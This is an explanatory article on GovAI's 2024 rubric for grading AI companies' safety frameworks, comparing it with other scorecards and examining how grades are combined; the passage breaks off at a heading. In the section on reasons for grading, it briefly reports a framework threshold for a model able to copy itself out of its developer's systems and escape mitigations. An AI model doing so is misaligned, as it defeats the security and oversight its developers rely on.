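# The 2024 GovAI Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks

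## AI safety frameworks and the case for grading them

The GovAI grading rubric is a scheme for judging AI safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies set out how they will keep catastrophic risks from their most capable systems at an acceptable level. Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed it in September 2024 in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. People outside the companies would give a framework a grade from A (gold standard) to F (substandard) on each of seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete. The paper grades no real company's framework, only five hypothetical ones that show what a finished assessment might look like.

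Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR helped Anthropic write the first framework, published in September 2023, and OpenAI released a beta version of its own that December. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks.

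### What a framework contains

Alaga and colleagues describe four components of a safety framework: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons, which METR excerpts, show how these work together. OpenAI first identifies a threat, such as someone with only basic technical training using a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It then tests whether its models reach a threshold called "High", which means they can give such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and must have appropriate security controls in place during development. A further threshold, "Critical", covers models that could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI requires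 safeguards for these models during development, even if it does not plan to release them.

Under OpenAI's governance arrangements, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of threats, but the company's leadership can override the group. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI remove this power.

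An if-then rule matters most when it requires a company to give up a lot. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI recounts that Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, only nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only nine had capability thresholds, and Cohere and NVIDIA concentrate on risks in particular domains rather than on catastrophe alone. Anyone comparing the frameworks clause by clause will therefore find some clauses with no counterpart.

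Alaga and colleagues define "catastrophic" harm as harm on the scale of at least 10,000 deaths or 100 billion dollars in costs. Earlier in 2024, Jack Titus had assessed two frameworks in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, using a looser definition: "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people".

"Acceptable" is harder to define. In the rubric paper, each company sets its own acceptable level of risk. This accurately describes how the frameworks work, but it makes grading difficult because two companies can both meet their own targets while one tolerates far more risk than the other. It also assumes that companies have stated their targets. Titus found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly declared what likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. He didn't think this was simply evasion, since methods for measuring AI risk were too new to produce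 precise figures, but he wanted companies to state their limits as clearly as they could and revise them as the research improved.

### The Seoul commitments

When the rubric appeared, four companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a developer of coding models. Thirteen more had promised to publish them under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments, and three of them already had frameworks. The other 13 were Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

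Each signatory agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each framework had to set out how the company would measure the risks of its models, the threshold at which a severe risk would count as intolerable, and what the company would do to stay below that threshold. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the threshold.

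The commitments are strongly worded, but the companies signed them voluntarily and kept a good deal of freedom. They would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the two host governments named nobody in the announcement to judge the quality of the resulting documents. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, predicted in the same announcement that the commitments would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Four months later, his colleagues proposed a rubric for making that judgment.

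*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that had published a framework as of September 2026. According to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven of the 13 companies that still had to publish one after the Seoul summit had done so by December 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still telling several companies, including Mistral and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai), to publish one.

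### Why grade them

Alaga and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to grade the frameworks, so that companies are not left to grade their own. They give four reasons in the body of the paper and a fifth in the executive summary. All five depend on assumptions that could be false.

The most modest reason for grading frameworks is that graders will find shortcomings, which companies can then fix. Titus's review shows that careful reading alone can find them. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI promised that if a model reached "critical" risk in any category, it would add enough mitigations to bring the risk back down to "high". But one criterion for critical risk in the autonomy category was that a model could copy itself out of the company's systems despite the security in place at the time. Titus pointed out that such a model could escape any other mitigations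 the company had prepared. He thought OpenAI should not train or possess a model anywhere near that threshold.

Readers could spot this problem without inside access, but it is harder for them to spot a plan that looks sensible and would fail. Titus noted that there were no empirical studies of how well mitigations prevent catastrophic AI risks, so an outside grader can judge vague or contradictory commitments more reliably than clear ones that may not work. Finding a fault helps only if the company then fixes it.

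A more ambitious hope is for a "race to the top", in which outsiders publish comparable grades and companies might compete to improve them. This would require people whose opinions the companies value, whether customers, employees, investors or legislators, to pay attention to the grades. The embarrassment of a poor grade would also have to outweigh the burden of earning a better one, and companies would have to find it easier to improve their safety practices than to improve the wording of their frameworks.

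Any incentive created by good grades would probably have to compete with strong pressure on companies to weaken their commitments. GovAI reports that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thought would itself be bad for safety. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment and found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The same revisions also added 173 new commitments, and Zhu relied on language models for much of the coding, which no second human coder checked. None of this counts against the rubric in particular, since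 these companies were not revising their policies in response to grades from it.

Anthropic's argument can also be read more hopefully. If a company will keep a burdensome commitment only when its rivals match it, it needs a way to tell whether they have, and comparable grades could help. But the grades would have to be precise enough to show whether commitments match, because two companies could both earn a B for their mitigations when only one of them is willing to pause.

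Alaga and colleagues also expect grading to prepare regulators, because officials who may one day have to assess frameworks under a law will do it better if people have already worked out how. In 2024 this benefit depended on future laws covering frameworks, which has partly happened. The European Union and California now attach legal duties to them, although the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary. A regulator's task also differs somewhat from a grader's, since a regulator usually has to decide whether a company has met a requirement, and knowing that its framework is rather better than a competitor's doesn't settle that.

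Titus, by contrast, worried that when companies look safety-conscious, people may see less need for regulation and policymakers may rely too much on self-regulation. He was writing about the frameworks themselves, but it seems plausible that good grades from independent researchers would make the problem worse.

The fourth reason is to inform the public, and this is perhaps where a letter grade has the clearest advantage over a long review. Many people who won't read a dozen technical policies will understand a D. But they could easily take a grade for a company's framework as a verdict on how safe its models are. A company might write an excellent policy and ignore it, or take great care and write almost nothing down. The rubric partly addresses this with criteria for whether a company will follow its framework, as well as for the framework's quality, but this only helps the public if headlines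 preserve the distinction.

One reason for grading, that it could help to build best practice, appears only in the executive summary. Graders need some idea of good practice before they can award an A, which makes this reason look slightly circular, but trying to apply a standard is a good way to find out what is wrong with it. Something like this had already happened in 2023.

### Earlier reviews

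On 27 October 2023, shortly before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published a list of 42 practices in nine categories for frontier AI companies. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Fifteen researchers then compared the policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues), released through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

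A company got two points for each practice it met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for each it failed, and at least two people checked every score. The group converted the total out of 84 into a percentage and then a letter grade, with an A for 90% or more and an F for less than 50%. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (both 75%), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%).

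Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues already hoped for a "race to the top", and they thanked Schuett, who later co-wrote the rubric, for comments. Their exercise also produced a lesson about best practice of the kind anticipated in the rubric's executive summary. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too broadly and should tighten it.

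The scoring had limits, which the group acknowledged by calling the work a rapid review and inviting criticism. Every practice carried the same weight, and a company could reach 50% by "maybe" meeting all 42 practices and clearly meeting none. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, apparently because it misread the government's request as being about user data rather than training data in general. More importantly for the history of the rubric, the group was scoring companies' whole safety policies, and only Anthropic had published a safety framework of the kind that the government's list called for under "responsible capability scaling".

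*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared Anthropic's policy with the British government's guidance on responsible capability scaling. Its main recommendation was that Anthropic and other companies should define risk thresholds that others can verify. The analysis was deeper than the 2023 scoring, but it covered only one company's policy and again used one government's guidance as the standard.

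Titus came closest to what Alaga and colleagues would propose. He drew up nine criteria of his own, adapting them from METR's original outline and from the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks. A good framework, on his account, should:

- cover the full range of potential catastrophic risks, including unknown ones;
- state how much risk the company will accept;
- define capability levels and risk thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible;
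- describe the evaluation procedures in detail;
- commit the company in advance to particular mitigations at each threshold;
- contain mitigations that would actually work;
- back the commitments with governance structures that ensure the company keeps them;
- provide for regular updates;
- make most evaluation results and methods public for models above the lowest level of risk.

He applied all nine to the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks and wrote up the results in prose. He thought both did more good than harm but were too vague and not cautious enough. On credibility, for example, he praised Anthropic for planning ahead for pauses and appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. But he also pointed to a clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if a reckless rival were about to cause a catastrophe. This clause might undermine the other commitments if Anthropic could invoke it whenever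 it judged a competitor reckless.

Much of the rubric therefore has precedents. Titus had already asked whether a framework would work, whether the company would keep to it and whether outsiders could see the results, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had already assigned letter grades. Alaga and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their criteria are general enough to apply to any company's framework, and six grades for each criterion let graders distinguish a thin commitment from a thorough one, where the 2023 reviewers might have had to give both two points. They also proposed arriving at the grades through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts see each other's anonymised answers, discuss them and may revise their own.

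The rubric allows finer distinctions than a checklist, but it is harder to apply. Scoring a checklist is mostly a matter of establishing whether a practice is present, whereas graders using the rubric have to decide how good the practice is and be able to defend how they distinguish a B from a C.

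## The seven criteria, their indicators and the grades

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, sorts its seven criteria into three categories, which roughly match the three outcomes that companies committed to in Seoul. Effectiveness (credibility and robustness) is about whether a framework would keep risks at an acceptable level if the company followed it. Adherence (feasibility, compliance and empowerment) is about whether the company will follow it. Assurance (transparency and external scrutiny) is about whether third parties can give good grounds for believing that the framework would be effective and that the company will follow it. Graders assess one criterion at a time, and each has two to four indicators, which are questions that help them choose a letter grade.

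| Criterion | Indicator | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Causal pathways | Is there a logical account of how the parts of the framework would keep risks acceptable? |
| | Empirical evidence | Do experiments or relevant case studies support that account? |
| | Expert opinion | Do specialists in AI safety or governance find it credible? |
| Robustness | Safety margins | Do safeguards start earlier, or go further, than strictly necessary? |
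| | Redundancies | Does the company use several complementary methods to assess and reduce risks? |
| | Stress testing | Does the company look for ways in which the framework could fail? |
| | Revisions | Does the company keep reviewing the framework and updating it? |
| Feasibility | Commitment difficulty | How hard are the measures to carry out, and does the necessary technology exist? |
| | Developer competence | Do the company's staff have the right knowledge, skills and experience? |
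| | Resources committed | Does the company set aside enough time, money and talent? |
| Compliance | Ownership | Is it clear who is responsible for implementing the framework? |
| | Incentives | Do those people gain by complying and lose by not complying? |
| | Monitoring | Does the company check whether they comply? |
| | Oversight | Do specific people, ideally separate from the implementers, supervise the work? |
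| Empowerment | Access to resources | Can the implementers get the time, training, funding and information they need? |
| | Autonomy | Are they safe from interference by colleagues with competing interests? |
| Transparency | Clarity | Is the wording understandable, precise, concise and consistent? |
| | Comprehensiveness | Does the document cover every key element in enough detail? |
| | Rationales | Does the company explain why it chose these commitments? |
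| External scrutiny | Expert review | Do independent experts review whether the framework would work? |
| | Implementation audits | Do third parties check whether the company has put it into practice? |

The paper's summary table lists the same question for clarity and comprehensiveness, apparently by mistake. The body text defines the two criteria separately, so graders should use those definitions.

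### Effectiveness

A high grade for credibility means graders find the company's main decisions justifiable, including its choice of threats, thresholds, tests and safeguards. They need an argument that connects these decisions to the goal of keeping risks acceptable. For example, OpenAI's rule about novices and biological weapons protects people only if the tests detect a model that could help a novice and the safeguards then stop the novice from getting that help. A grader would want evidence for both steps.

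The best evidence would come from controlled experiments or relevant case studies, preferably ones that other scientists have reviewed and replicated. Alaga and colleagues rank expert opinion lower because experts may not reach a consensus, and even a consensus would be only weak evidence that a framework works, since the experts may share a bias. Bias is probably the more serious worry, because Alaga and colleagues also mention a survey in which experts agreed to a remarkable degree about AI safety measures.

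The better kind of evidence often doesn't exist yet, and findings from other industries may not carry over to AI, so graders will have to rely on the weaker kind. If the graders are experts filling in a survey, their credibility grade is one more expert opinion. A strict grader might decide that no framework can earn an A for credibility until someone has done the studies, and nothing in the rubric seems to count against that.

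Following current best practice isn't enough to earn a high grade for credibility. Alaga and colleagues want graders to judge whether a framework would work, and the industry's best practices might not be good enough. Their example of an ideal framework is one under which companies would train no frontier models until they could formally verify that the models were safe. Every company could therefore follow all the recommended practices and still deserve a poor grade. This standard seems right to methodologically strict graders but harsh to companies. The alternative is to grade frameworks relative to one another, which would give an A to the best framework even in a reckless industry.

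A framework earns a high grade for robustness if it would still work when an unforeseen threat appears, a test misses a dangerous capability, or a safeguard works less well than expected. Graders would look for thresholds that trigger safeguards early, overlapping tests, and records of stress tests. A company might run a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the framework has failed and work out why, or pay outsiders to attack its assumptions. Alaga and colleagues warn that some measures may reduce risk too little to justify their downsides, and ask graders to take this into account.

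A company that keeps its framework up to date does better on this indicator, but Zhu found that updates often weaken commitments, so a grader has to read what changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is difficult when companies don't publish change logs with reasons.

### Adherence

A high grade for feasibility means that the company can realistically do what it has promised. Graders would ask whether the technology exists, or will exist by the time the company needs it, and whether anyone else has done the same thing. They would also look at the staff's track record, the budget and the deadlines. The criterion is meant to catch companies that rely on a safeguard they will later find they can't build.

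A company can do well on feasibility by promising very little. A pledge to pause is hard to keep, so the companies that weakened or dropped theirs made their frameworks more feasible. The same change should lower the grade for credibility. Readers who see both grades will understand what happened, but those who see only an average may not. None of the six limitations that Alaga and colleagues list covers this problem directly, although they concede that the criteria are probably not exhaustive and that it would be wrong to treat them as equally important.

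Compliance is about whether staff will do what the framework requires, even when it is inconvenient. A company with a high grade would have named the people responsible, rewarded them for complying and disciplined them for failing to. It would also run drills, protect whistleblowers, and have someone other than the implementers supervise the work. Some of this may appear in a published policy, but most evidence that it works is inside the company.

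All four compliance indicators concern whether staff follow the current policy. They don't obviously cover a company's leadership changing the policy before it becomes inconvenient. A company could promise to pause at a certain threshold, remove the promise as its models get close, and carry on without anyone breaking a rule. A grader could reasonably still mark the company down for compliance, since the criterion is meant to measure how likely the company is to keep its commitments, but the grader would have to go beyond the indicators. Leadership's freedom to change the policy looks like a good candidate for the missing factors that Alaga and colleagues expected others to find.

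A high grade for empowerment means that the staff implementing a framework have the money and authority they need and that others can't easily obstruct them. Without these, even sincere staff with a sound framework can fail. Graders would want to see budgets and approval procedures, and to interview the staff. Occasionally a published document is enough to raise a concern. For example, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which presumably counts against the group's autonomy.

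Resources come up under both feasibility and empowerment, so a company that underfunds its safety work could lose marks twice. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes the same problem in indices, where including two variables that measure the same thing gives it double weight in the total. It also warns against assuming that correlated variables are duplicates. In one index of e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 but may still have measured different things.

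A company could also do well on one resource indicator and poorly on the other. It might give its safety team a large budget and then make the team wait months for permission to spend it. Graders could avoid most of the double counting by judging how much the company allocates under feasibility and whether staff can get it under empowerment. The body text supports this reading, since it mentions red tape only under empowerment. But both indicators include funding, time, and social and political capital, and Alaga and colleagues do not list the overlap among their limitations.

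### Assurance

Transparency is the easiest criterion to grade from outside, because most of the evidence is in the framework itself. If a framework deserves a high grade, two people who read it should agree on what the company has promised. To be comprehensive, according to Alaga and colleagues, it should have enough detail for third parties to implement it on their own, much as scientists should be able to replicate an experiment from its published description. Ideally the company would also publish the results of audits and expert reviews.

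A vague framework will tend to lose marks on other criteria too. Without the company's reasons, graders can hardly tell whether its safeguards are credible or its plans feasible. They must then either give a low grade or admit that they don't know. These are different findings, because the company may have excellent evidence that it hasn't published.

For external scrutiny, graders look for explicit commitments to let third parties examine the framework periodically. Independent experts should review whether it would work, while the company is drafting it and whenever it is updated. Auditors should check regularly, perhaps once a year, whether the company has implemented it. Graders would need to know who the reviewers and auditors are, how independent they are and what the company has agreed to show them. A company earns this grade by submitting to scrutiny, so it could get an A even if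 the reviewers are highly critical. The reviewers' findings belong under the other criteria.

### What the letters mean

Alaga and colleagues define the six tiers by how fully a framework satisfies the criterion, how much it could improve, and whether the effort is in proportion to the stakes. A framework earns an A on a criterion if it fully satisfies it, could be improved only marginally, and reflects effort clearly in proportion to the risk of catastrophe. It gets an F if it completely fails the criterion, needs work in almost every part, and reflects far too little effort for that risk.

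These can lead to different grades. A company that has promised almost nothing may fully satisfy the feasibility criterion and have little room to improve on it, yet have made far too little effort. A grader could therefore deny it an A. This would address the problem of easy commitments, but the feasibility grade would then partly measure ambition, and readers could no longer take a low grade to mean that the company will struggle to keep its promises.

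The middle tiers are even harder to assign. If a company has generous safety margins and overlapping tests but has never stress-tested its framework, one competent grader might give it a B for robustness and another a C. Alaga and colleagues accept that concepts such as robustness are hard to measure objectively, so scores may be inconsistent. They regard this imprecision as partly deliberate, because nobody can yet specify exactly what a good framework contains. They also concede that graders need expertise in AI safety and governance, which is scarce. A difference of one letter between two companies therefore means little unless the same people graded both and wrote down their reasons.

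The rubric gives a letter grade to each of the seven criteria, as the paper's five hypothetical assessments show. Grading all 21 indicators would often take too long. For the twelve published frameworks, each grader would have to award 252 grades, compared with 84 for the criteria. A single grade for each framework, or one for each of the three categories, would be quicker but would hide too much detail.

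This compromise leaves each grader to decide how to weigh the indicators. If a company commissions annual audits but no expert reviews, its grade for external scrutiny depends on which the grader thinks is more important. A letter grade alone also gives the company little help. Alaga and colleagues admit that their rubric contains no sample commitments and can show a company what to improve but not how. Stelling and colleagues similarly object that criteria such as "robustness" don't specify what practices would satisfy them.

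### Combining the grades

The last of the six limitations is that the rubric gives every criterion the same weight. Alaga and colleagues imagine a framework with an F for credibility, an F for robustness and an A for everything else. The company would faithfully and openly follow a policy that doesn't work. They say that this would not be praiseworthy, and it is part of their reason for not recommending an overall grade. But they expect readers to combine the grades anyway, so they suggest a possible formula in a footnote:

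(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

The paper contains no worked examples, and the calculations below are not taken from it. They compare the imagined framework with another that gets a D on all seven criteria. They use the average grade within each category in the formula and set all the weights to 1.

| Method | F on effectiveness, A on the rest | D on everything |
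|---|---|---|
| Plain average, with A = 5 and F = 0 | 3.57 | 2 |
| Formula, with A = 5 and F = 0 | 0 × 5 × 5 = 0 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| Formula, with A = 6 and F = 1 | 1 × 6 × 6 = 36 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 |

The plain average is 25/7, or 3.57, which is nearer a B than a C, even though the framework wouldn't keep anyone safe. The average is this high partly because adherence has three criteria and effectiveness only two, which gives adherence three-sevenths of the weight. The OECD handbook warns that weighting variables equally can weight their categories unequally. Averaging the three categories instead gives 3.33, which is nearer a C but still far above the all-D framework's 2.

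Multiplying the grades seems better, since a framework protects people only if it would work and the company follows it. With F worth 0, the useless framework drops to 0 and the all-D framework scores higher. There is less reason to multiply by assurance, because a secretive company might be safe even if outsiders have no good grounds for believing it.

The result also depends almost entirely on counting an F as 0. Any framework with two Fs for effectiveness scores 0, whether its other grades are all As or all Fs. A geometric mean, which multiplies scores together and takes a root, has the same problem, and da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, note that it requires strictly positive scores. Counting an F as 1 and an A as 6 would remove the zero, but the useless framework would then beat the all-D framework by 36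 to 27, even though the letter grades are the same.

The problem arises because letter grades have an order but no natural zero and no fixed distance between them. In *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) call a statement meaningful only if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, 80 degrees is twice 40 degrees in Fahrenheit, but the same two temperatures don't have that ratio in Celsius. By their standard, comparing averages of grades is meaningless too. If the letters from A to F are worth 100, 95, 90, 80, 50 and 0, they are still in the right order, but the useless framework now averages about 71 and the all-D framework 80.

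Medians pass this test because they depend only on the order of the grades, but the useless framework's median grade is an A. Roberts and colleagues say that a meaningful number may not be useful.

Engineers have had the same problem with the "risk priority number". To calculate it, they rate a possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020) argue in *dP-FMEA* that the product isn't a meaningful measure, because the ratings only put faults in order. According to Quality Digest (2020), a newer manual for the car industry no longer uses the number.

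The weights in the footnote have a simpler defect. The formula is equivalent to (weight 1 × weight 2 × weight 3) × (Effectiveness × Adherence × Assurance), so the weights multiply every framework's score by the same factor and never change a ranking. If effectiveness gets a weight of 3 and the others stay at 1, the scores of 36 and 27 become 108 and 81. Using the weights as exponents, as the OECD handbook does for geometric aggregation, would let effectiveness count for more. Squaring the effectiveness score leaves the useless framework at 36, because 1 squared is still 1, and raises the all-D framework to 81. This changes the order as intended, but the result still depends on the numbers assigned to the letters.

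Graders could avoid the arithmetic with a cap, for instance by limiting the overall grade to the lower of the two effectiveness grades. The useless framework would then get an F and the all-D framework at most a D, whatever numbers the letters stood for. Graders would probably want a similar cap for compliance, since an excellent framework that the company ignores is no better than a useless one.

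## Grading from public evidence: surveys, Delphi studies and published scorecards

Alaga and colleagues propose three grading methods, two of which, surveys and Delphi studies, need no access inside the company. Searches of the research literature found no published assessment of a real framework on the rubric's seven criteria. Stelling and colleagues, whose assessment comes from the nonprofit SaferAI, also describe the rubric as proposed but not applied.

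Other researchers cite the rubric, though not always for the grades. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists it among four works that recommend such reviews, which only one of the rubric's 21 indicators covers. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index names five related projects, but not the rubric. The evidence on how well outside grading works therefore comes from scorecards that other people designed themselves.

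### Surveys and Delphi studies

For a survey, the organisers would send a questionnaire to independent experts on AI safety and governance from governments, universities and civil society. The experts would grade each framework on each criterion, using a short description of the criterion and its indicators. They could also explain their grades, say what they were unsure about and suggest improvements. Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 participants but expect that organisers will often have to settle for fewer, since relevant experts are scarce and the questionnaire takes a long time to fill in.

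The organisers would then publish the average grade for each criterion, ideally with the variance and the participants' reasons. An average of C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. If the experts are split, their reasons should show whether they read the document differently, which is a sign of unclear drafting, or agree on its commitments but disagree about whether those would work.

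The average grade is more precise when there are more graders. As a rough estimate, if the letters are evenly spaced and experts' grades have a standard deviation of one letter, the margin of error on the average is about 0.4 of a letter either way with 20 graders and at least 0.7 with seven. More graders would not correct a bias that they all share, so organisers also need to think about whom they invite.

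A Delphi study adds a workshop and a second round of grading to the same questionnaire. Before the workshop, participants get the combined grades and anonymised summaries of one another's reasons. The organisers may choose to repeat the process until everyone agrees. The discussion is most useful when one participant has noticed a clause that the others missed. In a survey, that person's grade barely moves the average, but in a Delphi study the others can go back and read the clause.

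Delphi studies take longer than surveys and are harder to organise, so more people may decline or drop out. Alaga and colleagues also warn that participants might defer to "leading" experts instead of following the best arguments. Anonymous summaries only partly prevent this, because people in a workshop can usually tell who is speaking. Organisers could keep the discussion in writing, or publish the grades from both rounds along with people's reasons for changing them. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the experts were persuaded or simply deferred to prominent participants.

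Neither method gives graders confidential information, but public evidence can sometimes show that a company has broken a promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. An expert using the rubric could give xAI a lower grade for compliance on that evidence alone.

### SaferAI's assessment

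Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria in an assessment published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. The criteria were adapted for AI from established risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, not from the rubric. They fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

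To avoid the vagueness they had criticised in the rubric, they gave each of their own criteria a checklist. One criterion is whether the company has defined the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, for example as economic damage for cyberattacks or deaths for chemical and biological weapons. A qualitative scenario also counts. If a company scores badly on this criterion, it can use the checklist to see what to write next.

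Scores can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher initially scored the criteria under three of the headings, and another scored those under governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency between companies, and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. They published more than 100,000 words of reasons for the scores, so a company or a critic can challenge any of them. But only one person initially scored each criterion, so nobody can calculate how often two people working separately would have agreed. The survey that Alaga and colleagues propose would provide that information.

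Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%). Cohere scored lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately compared the companies with mature industries and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54% by taking the highest score that any company had achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights. This is what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best available version of every practice, such as OpenAI's internal advisory group, G42's risk committee and Microsoft's named risk owners.

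| Heading | Median | Peer ceiling | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 15% | 12% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 21% | 20% |

The ceiling helps to separate practices that companies haven't adopted from those nobody has worked out. For governance it is 75%, far above the median of 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying a competitor. For risk analysis and evaluation it is only 39%, so the industry may need methods that don't exist yet.

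The figure is probably somewhat too optimistic, though. The highest of 12 imprecise scores will often be one that the scorers set a little too generously, and the calculation uses the highest score on each of the 65 criteria. It also assumes that practices from different companies would work together. Sixteen of the best scores belong to companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier, and they concede that such companies may publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

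The checklists make the scores easier to explain, but Stelling and colleagues admit that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds but set them so high that its tests would miss a dangerous model. It could also promise an outside audit and hire an incompetent auditor. These are serious omissions, and the rubric's credibility criterion covers them, though graders would struggle to assess it from public documents. A scorecard probably can't avoid the problem entirely, because specifying more precisely what graders should look for leaves them less room to judge whether a commitment would work.

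SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses, and G42 came third overall and second on governance. This matters even if the scorers did not favour G42, because a company advised by the people who write the criteria will tend to use the wording they look for. The scorers also used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the February 2026 revision removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The paper's figures describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. SaferAI updated its ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

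### The Future of Life Institute's index

The *AI Safety Index* most closely resembles the survey that Alaga and colleagues proposed. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The experts gave letter grades for whole domains, and the institute averaged them. The panel used the institute's own grading scheme rather than the GovAI rubric, although one of the seven, Robert Trager, leads GovAI's work on international governance.

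For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but the panel assigned the grades. The two scorecards are therefore not independent, so their agreement in ranking Anthropic and OpenAI highest is weaker evidence than it appears.

| Company | Frameworks grade, Winter 2025 | Frameworks grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
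| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

The index differs from the proposed survey in ways that make its grades harder to interpret. It used seven experts, well short of the 20 proposed, and not every expert graded every domain. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or what each thought most important. Each framework also gets only one grade, which doesn't distinguish a policy that wouldn't work from one that the company won't follow, as the rubric would.

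Small changes in the grades probably mean very little. Every change in the table is a single step. xAI dropped a step although its framework dates from August 2025, before both editions, and Alibaba Cloud rose a step without publishing a framework. The panel gained a member and new evidence about the companies between editions, which may explain both changes, but neither is evidence that a framework got better or worse. A small difference in score can also change an overall grade. OpenAI's score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, and its grade in the institute's table fell from C+ to C.

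The panel's outlook could also affect its grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. That doesn't make their grades wrong, and people who worry about a risk are often the ones who have studied it. But a larger survey could include experts who are less worried and show whether they grade differently.

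Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the method penalises open-source efforts. It publishes its models' weights, so customers decide how to adapt and deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that open models, which outsiders can inspect, are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection has some force against indicators that reward a company for monitoring how people use its models, since a developer can't do this once others run the models on their own computers. It is much weaker against Mistral's F for safety frameworks. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but hadn't done so when it was graded. A company that releases open weights can still write down when it would decide not to release a model, and Meta's framework covers open releases. Mistral could more fairly complain that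 Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also have no framework and still got a D-, partly because the panel gave them credit for having safety teams.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

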